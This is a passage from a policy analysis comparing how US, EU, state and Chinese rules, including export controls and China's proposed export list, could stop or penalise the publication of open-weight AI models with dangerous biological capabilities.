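Policymakers in Washington have argued more about where open models come from than about what they can do. Besides liability for hosting Chinese models, the options included sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said were "on the table", Lawfare reported. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials wanted the restrictions as retaliation against Chinese companies, which they accused of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers.

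Such restrictions would be poorly aimed at biological risk. They could stop American offices from using a harmless Chinese model while still allowing an American company to publish a dangerous one. They would also come late, because businesses already depend on Chinese models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts their share of the text processed by OpenRouter, a large service that connects users to many models, at about 61% in mid-2026. Liability for hosting would have some effect on a model as large as Kimi K3, but little on one that runs on a laptop.

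### What export controls can still do

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop access to a closed model quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Officials exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional protections.

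The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Users of a closed model receive its answers, not its weights, and treating this as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch", according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. Sending someone the weights looks much more like an export. But American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public, so publishing the weights can take a model outside the rules.

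An earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, made this exception explicit. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. Published weights were excluded, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer would no longer have needed one after publishing them. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and moved to rescind it formally in November 2026.

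Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something people need that only a few suppliers provide, such as advanced chips. The same rule of November 2026 would restrict how foreign companies rent advanced American chips in data centres around the world. It had not taken effect as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

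Controls on chips could slow a foreign developer that wants to train a stronger open model, and might make the largest models harder to run. They offer much less protection against someone who has already downloaded a model small enough for an ordinary computer. They also wouldn't stop an American company with its own chips from publishing a dangerous model.

Congress could instead require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a powerful model. That might lead to a constitutional challenge, because courts may treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. This seems sensible, since a developer could publish the weights if a court suspended the scheme for even a few days.

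### China's safety framework and export rules

China has no general ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content, intellectual property and users' rights.

The government's safety framework deals with catastrophic misuse more directly. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. Western researchers later tested this kind of data filtering. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, builds on the 2024 version and a second from 2025. Its preface concentrates on automated cyberattacks, links between AI and the physical world, and models that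 improve themselves. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignored it would not automatically be breaking the law.

China is adding binding rules in other areas. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which might eventually affect how developers test models before release, though it is not about biology.

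On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure.

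ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model met the first condition in October and only four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The third condition is the hardest to predict, because rankings differ and the draft counts varied measures, including general performance, safety and how often people use a model.

This formally gives the government a way to stop a release, but the government plans to make open releases easy. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source projects would get automatic licences, so exports could go ahead as soon as the developer registered them. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

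The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology that writes and adapts malicious code, but none of the banned AI technologies listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) concerns biological weapons. The draft's biomedicine section would ban exports of some technology for working with pathogens. The ministry says this is needed to protect public health and national biosecurity, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It is unclear whether that ban could apply to a general model that had learned the same knowledge.

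The lists were still a proposal in early December, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms, but exporters have had to register the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. Registration lets the government collect information and is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process had taken at most six days, hardly long enough for a thorough biological assessment.

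Chinese companies may respond to official concern before a law requires them to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' biological abilities to become dangerous soon too. Beijing could probably use the same informal pressure to discourage companies from publishing the weights of models with such abilities, but outsiders would have no rule to help them predict when it would.

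### One dangerous release under each regime

Suppose an American company finishes testing a new model on 1 February 2027 and finds that it exceeds the company's threshold for novel agents. The company's framework forbids releasing such a model, but the company publishes the weights on 1 March. It has a yearly turnover of $20 billion and has signed the Code of Practice, and it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.

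The Commission would already know that the model existed. If it learned of the test result in February, it could demand information and perhaps restrict the model's release in Europe, though it would have only four weeks to act. But the company could wait until 1 March to send its report, and by then the model would already be published. The Commission could still order the company to withdraw the model and fine the company up to $600 million.

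California could do nothing on 1 February, because a dangerous test result is not a violation. After 1 March, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking its framework, unless the company had first amended it. New York could also act by then, because its law would be in force. Each state could seek about $1 million for a first violation, a trivial sum for a company of this size.

The Commerce Department would have the best chance of stopping the release, if officials heard about it in time. They might hear from a worried employee or a competitor, much as they did before the June letter to Anthropic. They could then write to the company in February and demand a licence, but from 1 March they would have little left to control. The company might challenge the letter in court, though many companies would hesitate to publish while the case continued.

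A Chinese developer might have to register the release with the commerce ministry and, if the proposed rules had become final, could expect an automatic licence. The ministry might delay the licence if the developer disclosed its test result, but the published proposals do not require a biological test. The Commission could also pursue the company, but might struggle to collect a fine if the company had no business in Europe.

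| Authority | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Could demand information and perhaps restrict release in Europe | Could order withdrawal and fine the company up to 3% of turnover |
| California | No power to stop the release | Could seek up to $1 million per violation of the company's framework |
| New York, from 2027 | No power to stop the release | Could seek up to $1 million for a first violation |
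| US Commerce Department | Could demand an export licence, on contested legal grounds | Little control over the weights; could still restrict chips |
| China's commerce ministry, for a Chinese developer | Registration now; an automatic licence under the proposed rules | No control over foreign copies |

The size of the fine matters if a company treats it as a cost of doing business. In the earlier hypothetical example, publishing a model's weights added $500 million to a developer's profit. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that amount. The EU's maximum, at 3% of turnover, exceeds $500 million only for companies with a turnover above about $16.7 billion. A smaller company could pay the largest EU fine and still profit from publishing. A larger company could also expect to profit if it thought the Commission would impose only part of the maximum.
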